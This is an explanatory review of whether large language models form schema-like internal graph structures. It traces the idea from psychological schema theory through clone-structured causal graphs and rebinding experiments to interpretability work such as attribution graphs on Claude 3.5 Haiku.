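# Schemas in large language models: whether models reason with internal graph-like structures

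## Schemas, graphs and the inside of a language model

In psychology and cognitive science, a schema is a reusable knowledge structure with slots for particular details. Psychologists use the idea to explain how people understand and remember more than a text or scene contains. Researchers have recently applied it to large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. LLMs learn to predict what comes next in a text by training on very large amounts of text. Some researchers hold that LLMs form their own schemas during training, that these schemas resemble graphs (nodes connected by links), and that they affect how well a model does a task. How far this is true depends on what "schema" and "graph" mean, and researchers use both words in several ways.

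### Schemas in psychology

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett gave the idea its modern form. In experiments described in *Remembering* (Bartlett, 1932), people read a Native American ghost story and retold it later, and their retellings drifted towards what they already knew. *The Schema Spectrum*, a recent manuscript by Samiei, Precup and Richards on schemas in brains and AI, gives the example of readers of European background who remembered the characters as going fishing or sailing, when in the text they were hunting seals. Bartlett attributed such changes to schemas, and defined a schema as "an active organization of past reactions, or of past experiences". According to Brewer and Nakamura (1984), in *The Nature and Functions of Schemas*, he meant something unconscious and generic, which the mind abstracts from many instances and can then apply to new ones. One of Bartlett's illustrations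 was a skilled tennis player, who can hit a ball that arrives somewhere no ball has before, and so must have learned something more general than a set of fixed strokes.

American psychologists paid Bartlett little attention for about four decades. Interest returned in the mid-1970s, when several groups wanted theories that could deal with complex tasks such as following a story. Minsky (1974), in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, proposed the "frame", a data structure for a stereotyped situation such as a child's birthday party. The top of a frame is fixed and holds what is always true of the situation. Below it are slots, which can set conditions on what may fill them. A slot normally comes with a default that better information can replace. David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, worked on a similar idea. Rumelhart and Norman (1976), in *Accretion, Tuning and Restructuring*,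 described a schema as a network of interrelations among parts that are themselves schemas. On their account, to comprehend a situation is to pick suitable schemas and bind the particulars to their variables. The terms that have lasted are "slot" for the open place, "filler" for its content, and "binding" for the link between the two.

The standard example of a schema is a restaurant meal. In *Scripts in Memory for Text*, Bower, Black and Turner (1979) studied scripts, which are schemas for routine sequences of events, and used a three-line story in which John went to a restaurant, ordered lasagna, and later paid and left. The restaurant schema has slots for a customer, a dish, a waiter and a bill. John fills the customer slot and lasagna fills the dish slot. The story never mentions eating, but any reader will say that John ate the lasagna.

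Bower and colleagues also checked whether people share such schemas. When 33 students listed what one does in a restaurant, they mentioned 730 actions, and only four of those came from just one person. In later experiments, people who had read script-based stories tended to confuse actions in the text with actions that the script only implied, and did so more after reading several stories of the same type. When some actions in a story were out of order, readers tended to recall them in the usual order.

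Thorndyke and Yekovich (1979), in *A critique of schemata as a theory of human story memory*, accepted that schemas were a plausible way to describe human knowledge, but objected that the theory had so few constraints that it could be made to fit many results after the fact. The same objection applies, perhaps more strongly, to schemas in LLMs.

### A stored object, or a pattern that a network settles into

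Minsky treats a frame as an object stored in permanent memory, alongside many others. A situation evokes one frame, and a matching process then fills its slots.

One difficulty with this picture is that fillers depend on each other. Rumelhart and Norman pointed out that if a farm raises cattle, we expect its size and machinery to differ from those of a wheat farm. A list of slots with one default each does not capture this dependence, and Rumelhart came to think that none of the usual formats handled it well. In 1986 he, Smolensky and two other co-authors abandoned the idea that a schema is a stored object. "Schemata are not things," they wrote in *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models* (PDP stands for parallel distributed processing). They took the connectionist view, which explains thought by large numbers of simple units that excite or inhibit one another. On this view,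 a schema is a pattern of activity that the units settle into together.

Their demonstration was a small network that knew about rooms. They chose 40 descriptors, such as *oven*, *sofa*, *telephone* and *very small*, and asked two people to imagine an office, a living room, a kitchen, a bathroom and a bedroom, over and over, and to say which descriptors applied. This produced 80 room descriptions. Each descriptor became one unit, and the weight on the connection between units *i* and *j* came from how often the two descriptors went together:

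$$w_{ij} = \ln \frac{p(x_i=1,\,x_j=1)\;p(x_i=0,\,x_j=0)}{p(x_i=1,\,x_j=0)\;p(x_i=0,\,x_j=1)}$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if descriptor $i$ applies and 0 if it does not. The weight between two descriptors is positive if they tend to occur together (*stove* and *refrigerator*), negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero if they are unrelated.

To run the network, the experimenters held *ceiling* and one other unit on and let the remaining units update one at a time. A unit goes up if its total input is positive and down otherwise. Every such step moves the network uphill on a single quantity, the goodness of fit,

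$$G = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,a_i a_j + \sum_i \text{input}_i\, a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of unit *i*, and the network stops when it reaches a peak. Forty on-off units have $2^{40}$ possible states, about a trillion. From a single descriptor the network only ever settled into five of them, one for each type of room. With *oven* held on, it added *sink* and *refrigerator*, then *small*, then *toaster* and *coffeepot*, and ended at a typical kitchen.

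The network contains only weights between pairs of descriptors. No unit stands for "kitchen"; the kitchen is one of the peaks that those weights produce. Rumelhart and colleagues write that "nothing stored corresponds very closely to a schema". The network does have something like slots, however. The five size units inhibit one another, so in practice only one stays active, and the default depends on the room: *very small* for a bathroom, *medium* for a bedroom, *very large* for a living room. When the experimenters held both *bed* and *sofa* on, the network settled on a large bedroom with an easy chair, a floor lamp and a fireplace. The default for one slot therefore changed with the fillers of the others, which the stored-object formats had struggled to achieve.

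This is a toy example in which the weights were calculated rather than learned by the network, the data were adjusted slightly to bring out certain points, and every unit had a human label from the start. It shows only that slots, defaults and schemas within schemas can all arise from many pairwise connections in a network where no part is itself a schema.

A search of an LLM that finds no separate schema component is weak evidence that the model has no schemas, because a network can have schemas without storing them as separate objects. In the room network, nobody could cleanly remove the kitchen schema and leave the bedroom schema intact. The *drapes* unit is on in both the default kitchen and the large bedroom, so removing it damages both. The network still has a kitchen schema in the sense that the schema predicts what the network will fill in when given an oven.

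Samiei and colleagues want to revive the connectionist view, with LLMs as their main evidence. They point out that LLMs show three hallmarks of schema-based learning even though nobody builds frames or graphs into them. When new information in the prompt fits what a model has already learned, the model can easily use it without any change to its weights (integration). Information that fits only partly tends to get distorted (assimilation). Information that conflicts with earlier learning requires further training, which can overwrite old knowledge (accommodation). They conclude that LLMs have schemas, which are activation patterns that correspond to high-probability sequences.

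This evidence is about how models learn and does not come from looking for slots in the activations. Samiei and colleagues also accept that any memory in a distributed network would behave in the same three ways, so they treat "schema" as scientists' name for the abstract end of a spectrum of memory. That may well be the right approach for neuroscience. But a model could pass all three tests and contain nothing resembling a slot, let alone a graph, so the narrower claim needs evidence from the model's internals.

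### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current LLMs are transformers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The first, the attention block, consists of several attention heads that carry information between positions. Each head identifies which earlier tokens are relevant to the current one and copies information from them. The second block, the MLP or feed-forward layer, processes each position separately. Researchers often think of it as a memory that detects a pattern and outputs what the model associates with it.

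Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to a running vector at that position, the residual stream. Leaving out a normalization step, one layer does this:

$$x^{l+1} = x^l + \text{Attn}(x^l) + \text{MLP}\big(x^l + \text{Attn}(x^l)\big)$$

Zhang and colleagues cite *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) among their sources for this picture. Because the final vector is a sum, researchers can ask how much each head or MLP layer contributed to an answer.

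The units in the room network came with labels, but in an LLM researchers have to find out what the activity stands for. Single neurons are a poor guide because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers usually study features instead, which are patterns of activity that stand for something describable, such as "Texas". According to *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026), there is a good deal of evidence that features correspond to directions in the space of activations. A model can represent more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. To separate the features, researchers often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

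Researchers mainly use four techniques, including probing and ablation. Probing means training a small classifier to predict some property from the model's activations, such as which dish John ordered. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information, though the model may not use it. Ablation means switching off a component to see what the model can no longer do.

Activation patching means copying activity from one run of the model into another. For example, one could run the model on the story with lasagna and again with soup, copy one component's activity from the soup run into the lasagna run, and see whether the model now answers that John ate soup. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the effort to reverse-engineer models with methods like this, and *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) counts patching among its foundational techniques. A circuit is the part of a model's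 computation that carries out a given behaviour. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) credits patching with several results, including a circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, that identifies the indirect object of a sentence. Steering means adding a chosen vector to the activations to push the output in some direction.

### Three things called a graph

Any neural network is trivially a graph, because it consists of units and connections. Claims about graph-like schemas are more specific and fall into three groups that are easy to confuse.

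Some graphs show the path of a computation. An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output on a single prompt. For the restaurant story, it might link features for "ordered" and "lasagna" to a feature for the food John ate, and link that feature to the answer. Any computation with intermediate steps will produce such a diagram, whether or not it uses a schema. The diagram would start to look like evidence for a schema if the same pattern of links appeared repeatedly with other customers and dishes.

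Other claims concern representation geometry, the arrangement of a model's internal vectors. According to these claims, the arrangement mirrors a graph of something outside the model. If the scenes of a restaurant visit form a chain (entering, ordering, eating, leaving), the vector for ordering may lie closer to the vectors for entering and eating than to the one for leaving. The vectors can be arranged this way even if no later layer uses the arrangement.

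In the remaining sense, a schema is a template with a set of states, the permitted transitions between them, and slots that new contents can fill. In a restaurant template, ordering leads to eating, whoever the customer is and whatever the dish. Minsky described a frame as "a network of nodes and relations", which makes it a graph in this sense, and some recent work defines a schema as a graph-like framework or as a graph of transitions between states. Most people would use "schema" to mean a template. Templates are also the hardest to find evidence for, because a template determines what would happen with contents that the model has not yet seen. Neither an attribution graph for one prompt nor a map of where the vectors lie can provide that evidence.

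### Five questions for any claimed schema

Because the word "schema" is loosely defined and the tools have known weaknesses, anyone who claims that an LLM reasons with an internal graph has to answer five questions. None of them requires the schema to be a separate part of the model, so they are fair to both of the older views.

1. Can researchers read the structure from the activations? If the model has bound lasagna to the dish slot, a probe or some other measurement ought to recover that. The information may be spread over many units, as it was in the room network.

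2. Does changing the structure change the answer as predicted? The last two words carry most of the weight here. Enough damage to a model will change any answer. A convincing intervention swaps the filler of one slot, and the output then has John eating soup, with the rest of the story intact.

3. Does it serve new content? This is Bartlett's tennis player again. A model that handles only the customers and dishes it met in training may have memorized them, whereas a schema should accept an invented name or a dish that has never appeared in a restaurant story.

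4. Does a simpler mechanism explain the same data? A model might answer that John ate lasagna because "lasagna" is the only food word in the text, and an attention head copied it. Some psychologists did not think this sort of question worth much effort. Brewer and Nakamura quote John Anderson's advice, from 1981, to postulate structures that fit the data and not to worry about whether other structures would fit equally well. With people there was some excuse, since nobody could open up a reader and check. Researchers can record every activation in an LLM whose weights they have, and can intervene on any of them, so the excuse is much weaker.

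5. Does the method also find the structure where there is nothing to find? A flexible probe can sometimes pick up a pattern in noise, and a diagram of influences will have nodes and links whatever the network is doing. The obvious check is to run the same analysis on a network with random weights, or on data with shuffled labels. If the graph still appears, it came from the method.

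## Clone-structured causal graphs: a model whose schemas are graphs

*Schema-learning and rebinding as mechanisms of in-context learning and emergence* (Swaminathan, Dedieu and colleagues, 2023) defines a schema as a table of probabilities for moving from one hidden state to another. Such a table is a graph with weighted links. It is part of a clone-structured causal graph (CSCG), a statistical model that learns to predict sequences. A CSCG is not a transformer, and because the model is itself a graph, researchers don't have to search for one inside it.

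The group, from Google DeepMind, wanted to explain in-context learning, an LLM's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. They propose that the model learns templates during training, retrieves the ones that fit a given prompt, and binds the prompt's new words to the templates' slots. They call this last step "rebinding".

### Maps of rooms

CSCGs come from research on navigation. *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps* proposed them in 2021 as a model of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. CSCGs are designed to distinguish places that look the same. An animal that sees a grey wall may be in any of several corridors, and it can work out which one only from its recent history. A CSCG therefore has several hidden states, called clones, for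 the same observation, and it learns when each clone applies from sequences of observations and actions.

In *Graph schemas as abstractions for transfer learning, inference, and planning*, Guntupalli, Raju and colleagues (2023) used these maps as schemas. Two rooms with the same layout but different colours share a map and differ only in its labels. They trained CSCGs on six simulated 3D rooms, then placed the agent in rooms with the same layouts but new colours and lighting. They kept each of the six maps fixed, relearned its labels, and checked which map best fit what the agent saw. The correct map usually fit best within 1,000 steps and always within 2,000, whereas learning a room from scratch took about 50,000. This comparison slightly favours the schemas, because picking one of six known layouts is easier than learning an unknown one.

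In another test, the agent searched for rewards on a 4 × 4 grid whose symbols changed places every episode. The CSCG learned the grid in 9 episodes and then only had to relearn where the symbols were. A neural network designed for such tasks needed more than 10 million episodes to reach its best performance, though the CSCG agent had the advantage of a hand-written exploration strategy.

### Transitions, slots and emissions

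Swaminathan and colleagues applied the same model to text. The observations are now tokens, and the only action is to move on to the next one. A CSCG gives a sequence $x_1,\dots,x_N$ the probability

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_N \mid a_1,\dots,a_{N-1}) = \sum_{z_1,\dots,z_N} P(z_1)\,P(x_1 \mid z_1)\prod_{n=2}^{N} P(x_n \mid z_n)\,P(z_n \mid z_{n-1}, a_{n-1})$$

Here $z_n$ is the hidden state at step $n$ and $a_n$ is the action. $P(z_1)$ is the probability of starting in a given state. $P(z_n \mid z_{n-1}, a_{n-1})$ is the probability of moving from one state to the next, and these probabilities make up the transition tensor $T$. $P(x_n \mid z_n)$ is the probability that a state produces a given token, and these make up the emission matrix $E$. The sum runs over every possible sequence of hidden states. In a trained CSCG each state produces exactly one token, so $P(x_n \mid z_n)$ is 1 or 0, and any route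 that would produce a wrong token adds nothing to the sum. The probability of a sentence is therefore the total probability of all the routes through the graph that produce it.

The remaining component, the clone structure $C$, sorts the hidden states into slots. If $C(i) = C(i')$, states $i$ and $i'$ share a slot and must produce the same token, whatever that token is. In the story of John and the lasagna, $T$ would contain the link from ordering to eating, $C$ would put the positions after "ordered" and "ate" in the same slot, and $E$ would assign "lasagna" to that slot.

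$T$ alone is a schema. $T$ with $C$ is an ungrounded schema with clone structure. It fixes the order of events and which places must match, but contains no words. $T$, $C$ and $E$ together are a grounded schema, which can produce text.

The modeller decides how many clones each token gets, which fixes $C$ and $E$ before training. Training then learns only $T$, using expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between estimating which hidden states produced the data and adjusting the probabilities to fit that estimate. A CSCG therefore has slots because the modeller built them in, not because training discovered them. The experiments can show which graph training produces and what a model can do once it has such slots.

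### "Bank" and "bread and honey"

Clones let the model distinguish two uses of a word. The model represents "bank" with one clone in "river bank resort" and another in "one bank robber", so a path through the first clone continues to "resort" and a path through the second continues to "robber". Training separates the two uses because this improves prediction.

Routes can also merge. Suppose the training text contains "bread and butter" and "milk and honey", and both phrases go through the same clone of "and". The graph then contains routes for "bread and honey" and "milk and butter" too, although neither phrase occurred in training. Swaminathan and colleagues call this transitive generalization. If the two original phrases were equally common, the shared clone leads to "butter" and "honey" with equal probability, so "bread and honey" is as likely as "bread and butter".

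A model that looks only at the previous word would accept "bread and honey" too, but also "river bank robber". One that looks at the previous two words would reject both. A CSCG can treat the two cases differently because training determines, word by word, how much of the past a state carries. Training may not get this right, and the phrases merge only if it happens to run them through the same clone.

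### Fast rebinding, step by step

None of this helps with a symbol that the model has never seen in a given role. Swaminathan and colleagues handle this case with an algorithm they call fast rebinding. For example, suppose a CSCG has learned to reverse the list A B C D E. Its graph contains the route "[ A B C D E ] [ E D C B A ]", with two clones of every letter, one before the middle brackets and one after. The model is then given the prompt "[ K M N P R ] [", whose letters it has never seen in a reversal.

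1. The algorithm adds a tiny number to every entry of $E$ (one in a million, for the list tasks) and rescales the rows. Otherwise a single unfamiliar symbol would give the whole prompt a probability of zero.

2. For each position, it calculates how likely every token is, given all the other tokens in the prompt, both earlier and later.

3. It looks for positions where the actual token was among those the model expected, with a probability above a set threshold (0.1 for the list tasks). The brackets qualify. Their states become anchors, and the algorithm leaves them alone.

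4. It looks for positions where the model confidently expected something else. After the opening bracket the model expects A and finds K, so the states that produce A become candidates for rebinding, as long as none of them is an anchor.

5. It holds $T$ fixed and runs EM on just those rows of $E$. The A slot now produces K, the B slot M, and so on to R.

Both clones of A belong to one slot, so the rebinding also changes the second half of the route, which the prompt has not reached yet. The model finds the most probable route for the prompt and follows it through the states that used to produce E, D, C, B and A. Those states now produce R, P, N, M and K, the reversed list.

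This example assumes that the model already knows the task is reversal. If the prompt contains only a worked example, "[ K M N P R ] [ R P N M K ]", the brackets fit several schemas equally well, including one that moves every item forward one place and puts the last item first. EM tries bindings in all of these schemas at once. In the reversal schema, the first slot corresponds to K at both the start of the input and the end of the output, so its binding is certain. In the forward-shift schema, the same slot should reappear in second place in the output, where the prompt has P. Its binding remains uncertain between K and P, so EM favors the reversal schema in the next round. EM therefore chooses the task and fills the slots in a single process.

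### What the experiments found

The first experiment used GINC, a synthetic dataset that other researchers built to study in-context learning. Five hidden processes, called concepts, generate its text from one shared vocabulary. A prompt contains up to 64 short examples from one concept, and the model has to give the most likely last token. Swaminathan and colleagues trained one CSCG with 50 clones per token and another with 10. When the examples were 8 or 10 tokens long, the larger model was right about 97% of the time and the smaller one between 67% and 71%. When they were 3 tokens long, even the larger model was right at most about half the time. The larger model's graph fell into five clusters, one for each concept, and longer prompts narrowed down the model's position within the right cluster.

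GINC tests only retrieval, since every token is familiar and the model just has to work out which concept the prompt came from. When the prompts came from five new concepts, the CSCG did badly, as transformers had in earlier work.

To test rebinding, the group wrote a second dataset with 13 algorithms, such as reversing, repeating each item and transposing. Nine were for lists and four were for small matrices. Each algorithm came with five differently worded instructions. All the test lists and matrices contained tokens that had not occurred in training. Some prompts gave an instruction and an input, and others gave one worked example and then an input. The main variable was capacity, the number of clones each token received relative to the number of distinct contexts it occurred in.

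| Clones relative to contexts | Correct, given an instruction | Correct, given one example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 9% |
| 1.0 | 54% | 49% |
| 3.0 | 89% | 91% |

The largest model's graph consisted of 13 loosely connected clusters, one per algorithm. In the two prompts that Swaminathan and colleagues traced in detail, the model without rebinding could not distinguish reversal from the two shift operations, even with a full worked example in the prompt. With rebinding, it completed both prompts correctly, which is good evidence that rebinding accounts for the difference.

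Accuracy on some tasks was well below the average. The largest model reversed every list correctly when given an instruction, but rolled the columns of a matrix correctly only 17% of the time. However, the 100 prompts were spread over 13 tasks, so each of these figures is based on only a handful of cases.

In the last experiment, the group trained a CSCG on ordinary English and gave it five sentences, each with one word it had never seen. One sentence was about not having found life on other "terras". The model bound "terras" to the clones of "planets", then used it to complete a sentence about seven others that go around the sun. The other four replacements, such as "victors" for "winners", also worked. The five sentences demonstrate the method but are too few to establish a success rate. Each new word could also take the place of one the model already knew. Rebinding gives a new word the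 same pattern of use as a known one, so it could not teach the model a word that is used differently from all the words it knows.

### The conjecture about transformers

A CSCG would pass most tests of a claimed schema. We can read its graph from $T$, changing one slot's binding changes the output predictably, and the same graph works with new symbols. A CSCG is therefore a useful example of what a template with slots would look like if an LLM had one.

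Swaminathan and colleagues think that LLMs have something similar. A CSCG has to change its emission matrix to rebind, whereas a transformer's weights stay fixed while it reads a prompt. They call this "only a superficial difference", because one could unroll the few update steps into successive layers, so that the binding takes place in the activations. They conjecture that a transformer's layers hold many templates, made up of positions, contents or both, and that the model compares these with the prompt at different offsets. The best-fitting combination would then control which content reaches the output.

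The paper does not test this on a transformer. It argues by analogy, noting that CSCGs, like LLMs, acquire more abilities as they get larger. This is weak evidence, since extra capacity helps most kinds of model. The match on GINC is not much stronger, because the accuracies of CSCGs, transformers and LSTMs (an older type of neural network) all follow the same pattern, so we cannot infer the mechanism from it. There are also simpler candidates, such as induction circuits, in which attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict what followed it. The paper does establish that templates and rebinding are *sufficient* for some in-context learning, and it suggests probing other sequence models for each of the three parts.

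### Do transformers form such graphs?

Later work has tested parts of the conjecture, including a study of transformers by several of the same researchers. In *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning*, Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on random walks through a simulated room of 15 × 20 squares in only four colours. It predicted the next colour with 99% accuracy. They then asked for a short route between two places on a walk. The only way to find one with the transformer was to generate possible walks and check where they seemed to lead. This gave a shorter route than the original walk in about 30% of cases, and those routes were still nearly 17 times as long as necessary.

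The group then added a bottleneck that forced the transformer's output at each step into one of 1,000 discrete codes, and trained the model to predict three steps ahead. They counted how often one code followed another and used the counts to build a graph, which was close to the true map of the room. A standard route-finding program running on that graph improved on the original walk in over 99% of cases, and its routes were as short as possible. On GINC, a similar model's graph had five clusters, like the CSCG's.

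A version of the transformer with the same bottleneck, trained to predict only one step ahead, was just as accurate at prediction, but its graph merged different squares that had identical neighbours, and it found better routes in only 7% of cases. A model can therefore predict accurately with a bad map, so the results don't support the conclusion that the bottleneck merely exposed a graph the transformer already had. However, Dedieu and colleagues judged the plain transformer by its routes and did not search its activations for positions, so it may have tracked its location without being able to use it for planning.

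A study of mice supports the same conclusion. In *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, Sun, Winnubst and colleagues (2025) recorded thousands of neurons in each of 11 mice as the animals learned two virtual corridors with identical stretches of grey wall. The identical stretches produced similar activity at first, but with practice the activity became almost unrelated, as if each stretch had its own clone. Of the models the group compared, only a CSCG reproduced both the end state and the order of the changes. Transformers predicted the next sight accurately but did not form such separate states unless the training objective rewarded separation. Sun and colleagues explain that a neural network can predict correctly when two states differ only in the directions its output layer reads, so the rest of the activity can stay the same.

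So a transformer need not have clones to keep contexts apart, and might instead represent its uncertainty about the hidden state as a continuous quantity. According to *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026), Shai and colleagues found in 2024 that transformers doing inference on hidden Markov models (the broader family that CSCGs belong to) carry "belief states" in the residual stream that a linear probe can read. A belief state is a set of probabilities over the hidden states, given everything seen so far, and it is what a CSCG computes when it retrieves a schema. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports similar belief states in LLMs that infer the process from their prompt. These findings favour the retrieval part of the hypothesis but leave rebinding open, because a model can track hidden states while every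 token keeps its usual meaning.

### Can transformers rebind?

A CSCG can bind an unseen symbol as easily as any other because the algorithm can write any token into any row of $E$. A transformer has to represent the symbol as a vector and later turn that vector back into the right token. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) introduced "template tasks" to test this by training a model on one set of symbols and testing it on symbols it has never seen.

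Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *To See the Unseen*, using logic problems such as "If A then B. A. Is B true?" They trained small, 10-layer transformers to write out the reasoning and the answer. The models did well with familiar symbols, but the standard transformer failed when even one symbol was a token absent from training. It had learned never to produce that token, so it left the symbol out of its reasoning or replaced it with a familiar one.

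They also found a less obvious cause. A transformer has an output vector for each token, and during training the vectors of unused tokens drift together until the model can hardly tell them apart. Let $W_i$ and $W_j$ be the vectors of two tokens that never occur in the training data, and $W_i'$ and $W_j'$ the same vectors after one step of gradient descent. Then

$$\lVert W_j' - W_i' \rVert \le (1 - \lambda\eta + \eta r^2 p)\,\lVert W_j - W_i \rVert$$

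where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights), $r$ the maximum length of the final activation vector, and $p$ the highest probability that the model gives to either token on any training example. As the model learns that these tokens never occur, $p$ falls towards zero. Once $r^2 p$ is smaller than $\lambda$, every further step brings the two vectors closer.

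Lazić and colleagues found a way to fix this failure. They added attention heads that can copy an input token straight to the output, and trained on as many as 9,600 different symbols. The model with the most varied training could then handle one unseen symbol, but still failed when all of them were new. When they also froze the token vectors at their random starting values, the model could handle entirely new sets of symbols.

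This counts against the idea that the transformer architecture alone makes rebinding possible. It matters less for LLMs than it may seem, because an unfamiliar word in a prompt normally consists of familiar tokens, which the model has practised producing. The drift is also weaker in bigger models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the average cosine similarity between reserved, unused tokens (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) is 0.78 in the smallest model and 0.24 in the largest.

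Transformers do much better when the tokens are familiar but their meanings keep changing. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on arithmetic problems in which each token stood for a different element from one sequence to the next, so its meaning could be inferred only from context. The models reached nearly perfect accuracy and could also handle algebraic groups that were not in the training data. However, the mechanisms the researchers isolated do not look much like a graph with slots. One attention head copies answers from earlier facts, another mechanism recognizes the element that leaves others unchanged, and a third tracks which elements belong to the group and rules out impossible answers.

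*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes a transformer that can fill slots in a template in the full sense, but it has a modified architecture and weights compiled from a hand-designed algorithm. Finding out whether ordinary training on text leads to anything similar requires experiments on LLMs themselves, such as those in *Task Schema and Binding* (2025).

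## Attribution graphs: tracing one answer through Claude 3.5 Haiku

Circuit tracing is a method for finding the intermediate steps an LLM takes from one prompt to one answer, and its output is called an attribution graph. Anthropic researchers published the method in March 2025 in two papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method and reports tests of it, mainly on a small 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024.

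Haiku is a general-purpose LLM that nobody designed to have slots or hidden states, so its graphs are an obvious place to look for schemas. At least one later paper cites them as proof that LLMs have schemas. Each graph covers a single prompt, so the most important results here are those in which the same structure also works with other contents.

### A readable stand-in for the MLP layers

MLP layers are hard to trace because their neurons rarely stand for just one thing. Each neuron also applies a nonlinear function, so the effect of one input depends on all the others. Ameisen and colleagues avoid both problems by training a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to approximate the MLP layers using features that people can label. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input.

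"Cross-layer" means that each feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

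The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ measures how much of each feature the residual stream contains, and JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless that amount passes a threshold. The decoders $W_{\text{dec}}$ turn the active features from this layer and all earlier ones into a prediction. Training reduces the prediction error and penalizes activity, so that only a few features are active at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

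The replacement model uses the transcoder in place of every MLP layer and keeps the original attention layers. On its own, it is a mediocre copy of the original. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, its first choice for the next token matched the original's 50% of the time, in a fairly hard test that used only tokens the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. That figure does not apply to Haiku, but there is no reason to expect a better match there, because Haiku's transcoder had an average reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model.

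### Making the copy exact for one prompt

To study a particular prompt, the researchers correct the copy so that its output on that prompt exactly matches the original model's. They run the original, record how far the transcoder's prediction is off at each layer and position, and add that difference back as an "error node". They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on every other, and the normalization denominators at their values from the original run. Ameisen and colleagues call the result the local replacement model.

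The match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence of whether the copy works in the same way. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to image diffusion models, makes the same kinds of substitution and notes that none of them changes the output on the given input. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from it.

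Freezing attention and normalization makes the influence of one feature on the next linear, which means that contributions simply add up.

### Attribution, with numbers

The strength of the link from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight between the two. The weight is large if the source writes to the residual stream in the direction that the target reads from, counting any frozen attention heads that carry the signal between positions. The sum of all the links into a feature is its total input $h_t$.

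Take a feature that pushes the model to say "Austin", with invented numbers:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "say a capital" | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "Dallas" | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| error node | – | – | 0.3 |
| Total input | | | 4.0 |

Half of the feature's input comes from "Texas". If the threshold is 1, the feature is active. Switching "Texas" off would reduce the total to 2.0, still above the threshold. Setting "Texas" to −4, the opposite of its real value, would reduce the total to 0 and silence the feature. The researchers often have to use negative values to change an answer. They suspect this is because their features capture only part of each mechanism.

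### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the next step is to discard most of them. A feature can matter through intermediate steps as well as directly. In the example, "Dallas" supplies 12.5% of the input to "say Austin" directly. If it also supplies 80% of the input to "Texas", which supplies 50%, then another 40% comes from "Dallas" by that route, for a total of 52.5%. To do this for the whole graph, the method puts each feature's share of each target's input, ignoring signs, into a matrix $M$ and computes

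$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I-M)^{-1} - I$$

Each power of $M$ adds up the paths of one length. The method then keeps the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence on the answer. The reduced graph typically has a tenth of the nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour.

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. The researchers label features by looking at texts that activate them, then group features with similar roles into "supernodes". When the 18-layer model had to complete an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D mattered for this task, so the researchers grouped the three into one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method could produce all the groups they needed.

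The diagrams in both papers therefore depend partly on human judgement. *ADAG* (2026) and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) use LLMs to describe features automatically, but those descriptions are still interpretations.

### Tests on the original model

Because the graph describes the copy, the researchers test it in the original model by suppressing or boosting a supernode and checking whether other features, and the answer, change as predicted. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before they measured these effects, so the results could not have influenced those choices.

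Some of these tests are almost impossible to fail. If the graph has a direct link from feature A to feature B, suppressing A will nearly always reduce B, because the experimenters hold attention fixed and the effect passes through the same weights they used to draw the link. The informative results are the effects further along, on the features that B influences and on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues also typically tried the intervention at several depths and used the one with the largest effect, which makes the results look somewhat stronger.

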